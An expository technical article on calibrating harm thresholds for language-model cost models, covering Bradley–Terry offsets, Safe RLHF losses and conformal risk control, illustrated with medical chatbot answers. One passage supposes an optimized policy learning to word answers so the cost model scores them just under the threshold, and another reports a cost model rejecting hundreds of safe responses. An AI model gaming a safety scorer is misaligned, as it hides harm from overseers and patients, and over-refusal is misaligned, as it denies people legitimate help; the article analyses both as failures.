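# Setting safety thresholds after training, with absolute labels and conformal risk control

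## Cost models, comparisons and thresholds

Developers who want a language model to be both helpful and harmless often build two scoring models, one for each aim. The model that scores harm, called a cost model, is usually trained on pairwise comparisons, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the more harmful one. The resulting scores rank responses but don't establish a threshold, the score at which a response becomes too harmful to send. Developers can set the threshold after training the cost model by asking people to judge a few hundred more responses individually as safe or unsafe, then choosing a threshold that fits those judgments. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that give error bounds without assumptions about the underlying model, is then used to bound how often an unsafe response gets through.

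### An assistant that answers medical questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 patient questions about health to four public chatbots, asking almost all of them in late 2024. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 responses without knowing which chatbot had written which. They marked a response as unsafe if some element of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example in their instructions was advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby whose parents followed it. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages are out of date, but the physicians' judgments still show what an absolute label is. Each label applies to a single response and doesn't depend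 on how it compares with other responses.

Labels like these take specialists' time. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them, a panel of 29 board-certified physicians produced 12,747 annotations of whether actions would benefit or harm the patient. Few developers can repeat that for every new version of a model, so it matters how much they can do with a small set of labels.

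In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant is a policy π(y | x). Given a prompt x, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", the policy assigns a probability to every possible response y, and the reply the parent sees is sampled from that distribution. A reward model r(x, y) scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model C(x, y) scores how harmful it is, with a higher cost meaning more harm.

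A reply that only tells the parent to see a doctor does little harm but gives little help, and with a single score, whoever compares the responses would have to weigh one against the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate model on each set of rankings.

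### The constrained problem

With both scores in hand, the developer's aim becomes a constrained problem:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over users' prompts and π's responses, and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. This form predates chatbots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes it in robotics and control, where reward and cost accumulate over a sequence of actions. For a medical answer, the sequence is usually a single step, the whole response.

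Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a requirement that every response the policy could give have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that over all possible responses, so they limited the expected cost instead. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still give a dangerous medical answer. Suppose that nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth, which tells a pregnant woman to take isotretinoin, has a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the policy satisfies the constraint with d = 0.

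To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiple as training proceeds. The multiple grows when the average cost exceeds the limit, so that harm counts for more in the next round of updates, and shrinks when the cost is well below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, formulate the problem with a second constraint, which limits how far the trained policy may move from the initial policy. They also point out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained policy meets the cost constraint.

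### From comparisons to scores

The cost model has to get its numbers from people who never gave any numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a judgment depends only on the difference between two scores. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

P(y₁ is the more harmful) = exp C(x, y₁) / [exp C(x, y₁) + exp C(x, y₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)]))

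In the earlier example of the parent with a feverish baby, response y₁ recommends fluids and rest but leaves out that a fever over 38°C in an infant under three months needs emergency care. Response y₂ includes the warning. If the cost model currently gives them costs of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The model therefore predicts that about 82 of 100 annotators would pick y₁ as the more harmful response. Equal costs would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

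Training compares such predictions with annotators' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks y₁, the penalty is 0.20. If she picks y₂, it is 1.70, and the next update moves the two costs closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, these small corrections produce a function that can also score responses nobody has compared.

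That last step uses the formula for more than its inventors did. Bradley and Terry's model was used to rank sports teams, which play each other repeatedly. Public chatbot rankings also compare the same chatbots many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. A single medical answer, by contrast, typically appears in only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate a separate score for it. A neural network therefore learns the score as a function of the text, so a comparison involving one answer also helps to score similar answers.

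Sun and colleagues also derive the formula from explicit assumptions. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a bias to each score, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve somewhat like the normal curve. They wrote about rewards, but the algebra is the same for costs. The assumptions would fit poorly if a paediatrician and a layperson disagreed systematically about fevers, or if every physician judged a pair of responses the same way, since the formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

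Only the difference between costs enters the formula, so adding 10 to every cost changes no prediction, and comparisons alone don't determine the score at which harm becomes unacceptable. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) had raters judge answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 both in pairs and one at a time. The paired rankings covered 1,066 consumer questions and showed, on each of nine criteria, whether physicians preferred the model's answer or one written by a physician. When rating answers singly, on a separate set of deliberately difficult questions, raters judged 90.6% of the model's answers to be at low risk of harm. A hospital that wants to know how many answers it would have to hold back can use the single ratings but not the paired rankings, which would look the same if both answers in most pairs were dangerous.

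### Filtering outputs and constraining training

A response passes if its cost is below the threshold τ and fails otherwise, so a lower τ is stricter. Some papers use the opposite convention, with a parameter that increases as the system becomes more cautious. A developer can use τ in two different places.

In the first, τ filters the outputs of a finished model. The policy writes an answer to the parent, the cost model scores it, and the assistant sends it only if the score is below τ. Otherwise the assistant declines or tries another answer. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sample several candidate responses for each prompt and keep those whose machine score falls below a cut-off, and the system declines to respond if none does. They choose the cut-off from human ratings of a held-out set, because the raw scores have no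 scale that a person can interpret. In their example, text with a toxicity score of 0.85 may be very toxic in a workplace but acceptable in historical scholarship. The developer searches over values of a single number and doesn't retrain the language model.

A filter can meet any safety target by refusing everything, as Chen and colleagues note, so a useful one must stop harmful answers without losing most of the others. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same design, releasing a language model's answer only if a reliability score reaches a calibrated threshold. The inequality is reversed because high scores are desirable there, but the model behind the filter is fixed in both cases.

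The second place to use the threshold is in training, where the developer optimizes a new policy with the threshold as a limit, either by capping the average cost or by penalizing each response that scores τ or more. Chittepu and colleagues cap the average cost, though they write τ for the cap, which is called d above. They train under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, then score the new policy's responses to held-out prompts and release the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. Otherwise, the procedure returns "No Solution Found". This tests the new policy itself, but with the cost model's scores rather than physicians' judgments of safety.

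In both uses, the labels that set τ come from physicians who judged answers written by a fixed reference policy, π₀. When τ serves as a filter, π₀ still writes the answers, so the labelled ones remain a fair sample of those being filtered. When τ serves as a training constraint, an optimized policy π writes the answers instead, and physicians have labelled none of them. This policy may have learned to word its advice about fever so that the cost model scores it just under τ, whether or not the advice includes the warning about young infants.

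### Calibration sets, exchangeability and the risk target

The held-out, labelled responses form the calibration set. They must play no part in training the cost model, for the same reason that a teacher doesn't set an exam from the homework answers. Here is a very small one, with invented costs for nine answers in rank order and a threshold of 0.4:

```
cost    -2.1   -1.4   -0.9   -0.3     0.2   |   0.6    1.1     1.9    2.7
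label   safe   safe   safe   UNSAFE   safe  |   safe   UNSAFE  safe   UNSAFE
                  accepted               τ = 0.4         rejected
```

At the current threshold, the cost model accepts one unsafe answer and rejects two of the six safe ones. Lowering τ to −0.3 would block the unsafe answer but also reject the safe answer at 0.2, so three of the six safe answers would never reach a patient.

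Exchangeability links these nine answers to the next one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains it informally as the cases being equally likely to appear in any order. Nine scores leave ten places for a tenth: below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the eight gaps. If the next case is exchangeable with the nine and no two scores tie, each place has a probability of one in ten, regardless of the width of the gaps or the quality of the cost model. Only the ranks of the labelled cases are used to draw conclusions about the unlabelled one, and the formula for τ needs only a small correction for the case not yet seen.

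Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If a clinic draws 300 questions at random from last month's log, without replacement, and the next question comes at random from the rest of the same log, the cases are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw slightly changes what remains. Exchangeability is easily lost when the mix of questions changes. The questions that Draelos and colleagues used were split almost equally among internal medicine, paediatrics and women's health, while an app for new parents would get a very different mix. The model can also change. Partway through the data collection for that study, Meta switched its public chatbot from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, so 15 of the responses labelled Llama came from one model and 207 from another.

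The risk target α is the rate of failure, or the average loss, that the user will tolerate. The user must set it, because statistics alone cannot determine it. If α is 5%, the filter may accept an unsafe answer on at most five of every hundred questions, on average. How strict this is depends on how often the chatbot's answers are unsafe. If 5% of them are unsafe, a filter that accepts everything meets the target. If 13% are unsafe, the filter must catch at least eight of every thirteen unsafe answers.

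*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for turning a calibration set and a value of α into a threshold. The method leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and processes only its outputs. In one example, the model marks polyps in images of the gut, the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels it misses, and α is 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, the average loss was 9.87%. The threshold had no effect on the images in that experiment, but training a language model against τ changes the responses that τ is applied to. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant has 300 answers from π₀, each with a physician's verdict, and is about to train π. What can those 300 absolute labels guarantee, and for which policy?

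## Why comparisons do not fix a threshold

Many cost models fit the same comparisons equally well. A threshold that works for one can fail badly for another, so the developer needs those 300 labels.

### Costs without a zero point

The Bradley–Terry probability that y₁ is more harmful than y₂ is σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where σ(z) is short for 1 / (1 + e^−z). Adding a constant k to every cost gives

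[C(x, y₁) + k] − [C(x, y₂) + k] = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)

so every predicted probability stays the same, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes for reward models. The training penalty stays the same too. But an answer with a cost of 0.5, which passes a threshold of 1, fails it once k is 1. A large enough k would make that threshold reject every answer in the data, and no comparison would count against the shifted model.

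This constant doesn't matter if the developer sets τ after training. If every cost rises by k, the τ the developer chooses from the labels also rises by k, and the filter accepts the same answers.

The problem is worse when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, as they usually do and as they did for Safe RLHF, because the added amount can then differ from prompt to prompt. Let b(x) be any function of the prompt, and let C′(x, y) = C(x, y) + b(x). Both responses in a pair share the prompt x, so b(x) cancels and C′ predicts the same probabilities as C.

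These are also the only cost models that do so. Suppose that C and C′ predict the same probability for every pair of responses to x. Since σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal differences:

C′(x, y₁) − C′(x, y₂) = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)

and therefore

C′(x, y₁) − C(x, y₁) = C′(x, y₂) − C(x, y₂)

The two cost models differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt x. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore determine the costs only up to an unknown additive constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

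Two prompts are enough to show the damage. One is the question about the feverish baby, and the other comes from a pregnant woman who asks whether to continue taking isotretinoin for her acne. In this invented example, C′ equals C for the fever question and C − 4 for the isotretinoin question:

| Answer | Label | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever: leaves out the warning about young infants | unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
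| Fever: includes the warning | safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Isotretinoin: "carry on taking it" | unsafe | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Isotretinoin: "stop and call your doctor" | safe | −1.0 | −5.0 |

Both models still predict 82% for the fever pair, and 99% for annotators picking the advice to continue isotretinoin as the more harmful answer in its pair. A threshold of 1 separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones under C, but accepts the isotretinoin advice under C′. No other threshold works for C′, because any τ low enough to reject that advice also rejects the safe fever answer, which scores 0.5. A trained network does give each prompt a definite offset, but this comes from the network's starting weights and patterns in the text, and cannot be checked with the comparisons.

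Annotators could compare answers to different prompts instead. Sun and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. They favour mixing prompts because the two responses then differ more in quality on average, which makes annotators' choices more reliable. Such comparisons would also help determine the offsets relative to one another. If annotators had to choose the more harmful of the two unsafe answers in the table, C would predict that 88% of them pick the isotretinoin advice, and C′ would predict 12%. Enough of these judgments would leave only the single constant k undetermined. But annotators would have to weigh a missed infection in a baby against birth defects, and their choices still wouldn't show whether either answer was acceptable.

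According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), applications such as safety gating need an extra calibration layer that converts Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities. If that layer takes only the score as input, it applies the same conversion to every prompt, so it can correct k but not b(x).

### Safety signs in the training loss

Dai and colleagues fixed the zero during training, by using annotators' judgments of whether each response was safe. They gave each response a sign s, which is +1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the resulting loss in full:

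L = −E[log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) + log σ(s_l C(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one. The first average is the ordinary penalty for comparisons. The second penalizes the model for giving a safe response a positive cost or an unsafe response a negative one.

Dai and colleagues justify the second average by imagining a response y₀ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Calling a response y unsafe then means judging it more harmful than y₀, which has Bradley–Terry probability σ(C(x, y) − 0). Because the cost of y₀ is 0 for every prompt, adding b(x) to the other costs changes these probabilities, so the labels determine the offset that the comparisons could not determine.

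The two fever answers have costs of 2.0 and 0.5. The comparison between them adds 0.20 to the loss, and the unsafe label on the first answer adds 0.13. The safe label on the second answer adds 0.97, because its cost is positive and a safe answer should have a negative cost. The next update will mostly lower that cost.

With the zero fixed, the developer still has to choose a threshold. A cost of 0 means a predicted 50% chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe, so a threshold of 0 would be lax for medical advice. Rejecting every answer with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe would require τ = log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and would work only if the model's probabilities were accurate.

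Chittepu and colleagues also treat a cost above 0 as harmful, but they leave out the "additional loss terms that expand the margins in cost modeling". If those are the terms that contain the safety signs, annotators' labels no longer determine where zero falls on their cost scale.

### Can comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can drown out the safety signs. K responses to a prompt have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the comparisons multiply faster. Their toy case has a very safe response with a cost C₁ of −0.9 and a slightly more harmful one, also labelled safe, with a cost C₂. In N comparisons annotators always pick the slightly more harmful response, while K labels call it safe. The parts of the loss that contain C₂ are

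L(C₂) = −N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂)

Raising C₂ reduces the comparison penalty and increases the label penalty. The two effects balance where the derivative is zero, at

σ(C₂) = (N/K) / (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁))

For C₁ = −0.9 and C₂ = 0.1, the left side is 0.525 and the denominator on the right is 1 + e ≈ 3.72, so N/K must be about 1.95. Five responses make ten pairs, so N/K = 2. The best value of C₂ is then slightly above 0.1, so a response that annotators labelled safe fails a threshold of zero.

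The result depends on C₁ staying at −0.9, but in actual training C₁ can move too, and nothing in the toy case stops it from falling. Lowering C₁ reduces both the comparison penalty, by widening the gap between the two responses, and the penalty from the very safe response's own label. With N/K still at 2, the best value of C₂ falls to zero when C₁ reaches −log 3, or about −1.10, and to −0.52 when C₁ reaches −2. If both costs can move, the loss has no finite minimum. Both costs keep falling, and C₂ ends up negative, as the response's safe label requires. If both start at zero, however, C₂ rises for a while before it falls, so a network that stops training early, or that can't push C₁ much lower, could still give that response a positive cost.

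The toy case also gives the response fewer labels than comparisons. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues use, every pair includes a safety label for each response, so a response's label counts once for each of its comparisons. N/K is then 1, and the balance falls at C₂ = C₁/2. Even with C₁ held at −0.9, C₂ is −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a second example, with a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model already ranks correctly. The safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one has a cost of 2.61. The calculation uses the safe response as y_w, but Dai and colleagues define y_w as the more harmful response. With their definitions, the loss is about 0.44.

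The experiments are more convincing than the algebra. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model without comparisons, on 2,500 prompt–response pairs labelled safe or unsafe, and tested it against Safe RLHF's cost model on responses to 1,000 prompts. When Safe RLHF's language model wrote the responses, Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, and human experts judged 86 of those safe. The new cost model passed 786, and the experts judged 714 of those safe. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe responses. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to alarming words. One response it scored as unsafe was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

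The new model also passed 72 unsafe responses, against 8 for the old one, so its violation rate was 7.2% rather than 0.8%. Counts at a single threshold can't show whether the zero was badly placed or the ranking was bad. If the zero was the main fault, a higher τ would have let Safe RLHF's cost model pass many more safe responses and few more unsafe ones. If the model scored harmless refusals above dangerous instructions because the refusals contained alarming words, no τ would have produced that improvement.

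### An option to reject every answer

Annotators can also mark the limit of what is acceptable while they compare responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds an "outside option" to each comparison, which lets the annotator reject all the responses. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a similar label for pairs with no valid response, but its creators dropped those pairs before training.

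Rho and Lee score quality rather than harm, so high scores are good. Each response yᵢ has a utility u(x, yᵢ), and rejecting everything has a utility u₀(x). The value of u₀ depends on the prompt, because people tolerate fewer errors in a factual answer than in a creative one. The annotator's choice also includes some random noise on each utility, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which leads to the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry. If R(x, yᵢ) = u(x, yᵢ) − u₀(x), the probabilities for J responses are

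P(choose yᵢ) = exp R(x, yᵢ) / [1 + exp R(x, y₁) + … + exp R(x, y_J)]

P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + exp R(x, y₁) + … + exp R(x, y_J)]

Dividing the first by the second removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

R(x, yᵢ) = log P(choose yᵢ) − log P(reject all)

The score R is the log-odds of accepting this response rather than rejecting everything. It is positive when the response is better than the annotator's limit for that prompt, and −R can serve as a cost that is zero at the same limit.

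Suppose two answers to a question about fever have scores of 1.0 and −0.5. Annotators would choose the better one 63% of the time, the worse one 14% of the time and neither 23% of the time. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the odds of choosing one answer over the other unchanged, but the share of annotators who reject both drops to 4%. The rejection rate can therefore be used to detect an offset that can't be detected from comparisons alone.

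Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. A small language model continued 1,000 reviews from the IMDB dataset, and a continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier rated its sentiment as positive. A false acceptance was an unacceptable continuation with a learned score above zero. The system made 104 false acceptances when it generated one continuation per review, and 210 when it generated 32 and kept the one with the highest learned score. Picking the highest of 32 scores favours responses that the reward model has overrated, so errors increased with more candidates even though a score of zero had a clear meaning.

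A modified system cut the 210 false acceptances to 63, a reduction of 70%. It generated 16 continuations, stopped if the best score exceeded 0.599, and otherwise generated 16 more and required a score above 0.748. The average quality of its choices fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. No person judged any of the responses. Rho and Lee computed both thresholds after training, from the reward model's scores on prompts where acceptable responses were rare. The 70% reduction is therefore at least as much evidence for setting a stricter threshold after training as for the outside option.

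### Heavy tails and the dead zone

Fixing the zero doesn't guarantee that costs far from it have the right size. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. One route is good, a second is bad and a third is slightly worse than the second. Three comparisons rank the routes correctly but don't show how much better the good one is. The paper's method therefore lets a person sort routes into groups and specify how far apart the groups should be. Repeated comparisons could supply some of this information, since an 82 to 18 split among annotators suggests a smaller difference than a 95 to 5 split. But if everyone agrees, the comparisons only show that the difference is large.

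In robotics, one collision often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs and pull up the average (a heavy-tailed distribution). Li and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry training produces learned costs with a more symmetric distribution and too low an average, so a policy can satisfy the learned constraint on average cost while breaking the real one. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require symmetry, and a more likely cause is that separating costs that are already far apart barely reduces the training penalty, since a correctly ordered pair with a difference of 5 has a penalty of less than 0.01.

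The PbCRL method starts with the same device as Safe RLHF, an imagined trajectory (sequence of actions) whose true cost equals the safety limit and whose learned cost, C, is 0. It then adds a "dead zone" of width δ above zero by changing the penalty for unsafe trajectories from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ). With δ = 1, an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.97 instead of 0.47, so training pushes its learned cost up harder.

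The table gives the true costs that policies incurred on six simulated robot tasks, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a policy trained with the true cost function, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

| Task | Limit | Standard Bradley–Terry | PbCRL | True cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5.03 |
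| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

Standard Bradley–Terry training exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, while PbCRL stayed within it on all six but earned 3% to 22% less reward. In a preliminary test on a small language model, a judge model rated PbCRL's responses more harmless than a baseline's in 82.1% of comparisons, and Safe RLHF's in 76.5%.

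The theory supports a weaker claim than the experiments suggest. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories and so makes high costs more common, but they don't prove that the learned costs match the true ones. The width of the dead zone, δ, also needs tuning, since a value of 0.1 helped only slightly and a value of 2 made the policy too cautious. The heavy tail matters much less for a filter than for a limit on average cost, because a filter with τ = 1 rejects an answer whether its cost is 5 or 50.

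### Setting the threshold afterwards

The best argument for leaving τ out of training is that standards change. A hospital may want a stricter filter after an incident, or a looser one for staff than for patients. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this choice for a model that predicts the probability of some outcome, such as an answer being unsafe. The best rule is to block the answer if that probability is at least

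c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of blocking a safe answer and c_FN the cost of sending an unsafe one. If sending an unsafe answer is nine times as bad, the hospital should block answers with a probability of 10% or more. If it later decides that the ratio is 19 to 1, the cut-off drops to 5% and nobody has to retrain the model.

The hospital could instead build the nine-to-one ratio into the training loss, but Gans shows that this can make the model learn less. Together with the usual limits on a model's complexity, the weights can push the scores of a moderately risky answer and a very risky one so close together that no later threshold can separate them. Under Gans's conditions, training without such weights is at least as good for every later decision. The main condition is that weighting the loss reduces the gain from learning more, which developers have to check case by case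 for some common weightings. Weighted training can also be better if people find it too hard to turn probabilities into good decisions, because the weighted model's output already takes the preferences into account.

This theory assumes that training aims at accurate probabilities, which comparisons alone don't produce. It therefore supports training on unweighted safety labels and choosing the cut-off later, not training on comparisons alone.

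A more practical reason to wait is that labels can be scarce. Dai and colleagues needed a safety label for every response in their harmlessness data, and Pandit and colleagues needed 2,500. A medical developer with 300 verdicts from physicians can estimate a single threshold much more reliably than the weights of a neural network. Keeping those verdicts out of training also leaves them available for calibration.

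But a threshold can't change the order of the scores. In the earlier example of nine answers, no threshold could block the unsafe answer at −0.3 without also blocking half of the safe ones. Better labels for setting τ wouldn't help, but training the cost model on those labels might have made it score these answers correctly.

Offsets between prompts are harder to notice, because the overall violation rate can still meet the target. Suppose half the questions are about fevers and half are about isotretinoin, and one answer in ten is unsafe for each kind of question. The answers have the C′ costs from the two-prompt table. With τ = 1, the filter blocks every unsafe fever answer and lets through every unsafe isotretinoin answer. The overall violation rate is 5%, which meets a 5% risk target, but the filter gives pregnant women no protection. Separate thresholds for groups of prompts can correct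 this if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough labels in each.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a stricter limit could make up for a badly learned cost. On the Goal task, where the true limit is 20, they trained policies with standard Bradley–Terry costs against limits of 20, 18, 15 and 10. Stricter limits reduced the true cost, but these policies lost more reward than PbCRL's did for comparable safety. Each new limit also required training another policy, so the experiment is better evidence about thresholds as training constraints than about filters.

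### Constraints relative to the reference policy

Another way to deal with an unknown zero is to avoid needing one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the new policy to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen margin m. In terms of costs, the constraint is

E[C(x, y) under π₀] − E[C(x, y) under π] ≥ m

where both averages use the same distribution of prompts. Adding b(x) to every cost raises both averages by E[b(x)], which cancels in the subtraction. The constraint is therefore the same for every cost model that fits the within-prompt comparisons equally well.

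Suppose π₀ gives the safe and unsafe isotretinoin answers equally often, and π gives the safe one nine times out of ten. The average cost falls from 1.5 to −0.5 under C, and from −2.5 to −4.5 under C′. The improvement is 2 under both models, even though π₀'s average is above zero under C and below zero under C′.

The constraint can't show whether the improvement is enough. Huang and colleagues note that a developer can convert an absolute limit d into a margin by subtracting it from π₀'s average cost, but setting d still requires a zero point on the cost scale. The margin also applies to an average over all prompts, so a large improvement on fever questions can offset worse answers about isotretinoin.

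A developer can also score individual responses relative to the reference policy π₀. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces a response's reward with the share of π₀'s responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. The paper uses this score as a training reward, but the same idea gives a cost between 0 and 1, equal to the share of π₀'s responses to the prompt that are less harmful than this one. The cost depends only on the order of responses within a prompt, so b(x) drops out without any labels, although the developer has to sample several responses from π₀ for each prompt.

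A threshold of 0.9 on this cost would reject roughly the most harmful tenth of π₀'s answers to each prompt. If π₀ handles fever questions well, most of the answers rejected there would be safe. If half its answers about isotretinoin are dangerous, the threshold would still accept most of the dangerous ones. To choose a threshold that limits harm, the developer has to know how many of π₀'s answers are unsafe, which requires absolute labels.

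## Collecting absolute labels and choosing the risk to bound

To find out how often π₀'s answers are unsafe, the developer takes a random sample of the questions patients ask, has π₀ answer them, and asks physicians to judge the answers. The guarantee covers only questions and answers like those in the sample. The developer also must choose which rate to limit, because a 5% limit on one rate can allow ten times as many unsafe answers as a 5% limit on another.

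### Which answers to label

Physicians should label every sampled answer, including those with high costs, because the developer hasn't chosen τ yet and needs to know what each possible τ would let through. Chen and colleagues also have raters score every candidate response. They draw prompts independently from one distribution and assume that the machine scorer is independent of the ratings. If the cost model had trained on the physicians' verdicts, it would separate these answers better than new ones, and the threshold would be too lax.

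If the assistant writes several answers and sends only the best one, physicians should judge the one it sends. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) shows why with image generators that use an automatic verifier to choose among several candidates. In a simulation with 256 candidates per prompt, calibrating on all candidates kept the failure rate across them at 30%, but the failure rate among those selected reached 64%. This happened for the same reason that Rho and Lee's false acceptances rose with more candidates. On three real image models with four candidates each, calibrating on the released images lowered the failure rate by 9 to 17 percentage points.

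Because physicians' time is expensive, a developer may want to label only borderline answers, whose costs lie near the likely threshold. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 logged answers are borderline, and physicians label 100 of those and 100 of the rest. At the current τ, they find 20 accepted unsafe answers in the borderline group and one in the other. The raw rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%, but this counts borderline answers far too heavily. To correct it, the developer divides each loss Lᵢ (here 1 for an accepted unsafe answer and 0 otherwise) by qᵢ, the probability of choosing that answer for labelling:

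estimated risk = (1/N) × sum of Lᵢ/qᵢ over the labelled answers

Here N is 10,000, and qᵢ is 1/10 for borderline answers and 1/90 for the others. The estimate is (20 × 10 + 1 × 90)/10,000, or 2.9%. It is less stable than you might expect from the number of labels, because the single unsafe answer from the larger group counts as 90 answers. Finding a second would raise the estimate to 3.8%.

If physicians had labelled only borderline answers, qᵢ would be zero for the other 9,000, and no weighting could account for the unsafe answers among them. These include the cost model's worst mistakes, which are dangerous answers that it gave very low costs.

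The developer can't calculate weights for red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful responses, because nobody knows how likely a patient is to send one. The error can also go either way. With these prompts, the developer will usually overestimate how often the assistant gives unsafe answers, but may also overestimate the share of those answers that the filter catches, since instructions for making a poison are easier to recognize than an answer about fever that leaves out one warning.

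### Four risks from the same labels

Suppose physicians label 200 randomly sampled answers and rate the severity of each unsafe one from 1 to 10. The numbers are invented:

| Cost | Answers | Unsafe | Severity of each unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 40 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| −2 to −1 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 50 | 2 | 3, 5 |
| 0 to 1 | 30 | 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| 1 or more | 20 | 10 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 |

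Let U be 1 if an answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and write C for its cost. The developer could limit any of these:

- violation rate = P(U = 1 and C < τ)
- miss rate = P(C < τ given U = 1)
- unsafe share of accepted answers = P(U = 1 given C < τ)
- CVaR = [1/(1 − β)] × the integral of Q(p) from p = β to 1

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. Q(p) is the p-th quantile of severity, where safe and rejected answers count as zero. With β = 0.95, CVaR is the average severity in the worst 5% of cases, here the worst 10 of 200.

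| τ | Accepted | Unsafe and accepted | Violation rate | Miss rate | Unsafe share | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 180 | 10 | 5% | 50% | 5.6% | 4.2 |
| 0 | 150 | 5 | 2.5% | 25% | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| −1 | 100 | 3 | 1.5% | 15% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| −2 | 40 | 2 | 1% | 10% | 5.0% | 1.8 |

Tightening the threshold from −1 to −2 raises the unsafe share from 3% to 5%, because the stricter filter removes 60 more answers, only one of them unsafe. It still accepts two unsafe answers, with severities of 8 and 10. The other three risks can only fall or stay the same as τ falls, and basic conformal risk control relies on that property. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) point out in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* that the false discovery rate, the general name for this kind of share, does not have that property, so bounding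 the unsafe share requires a different procedure.

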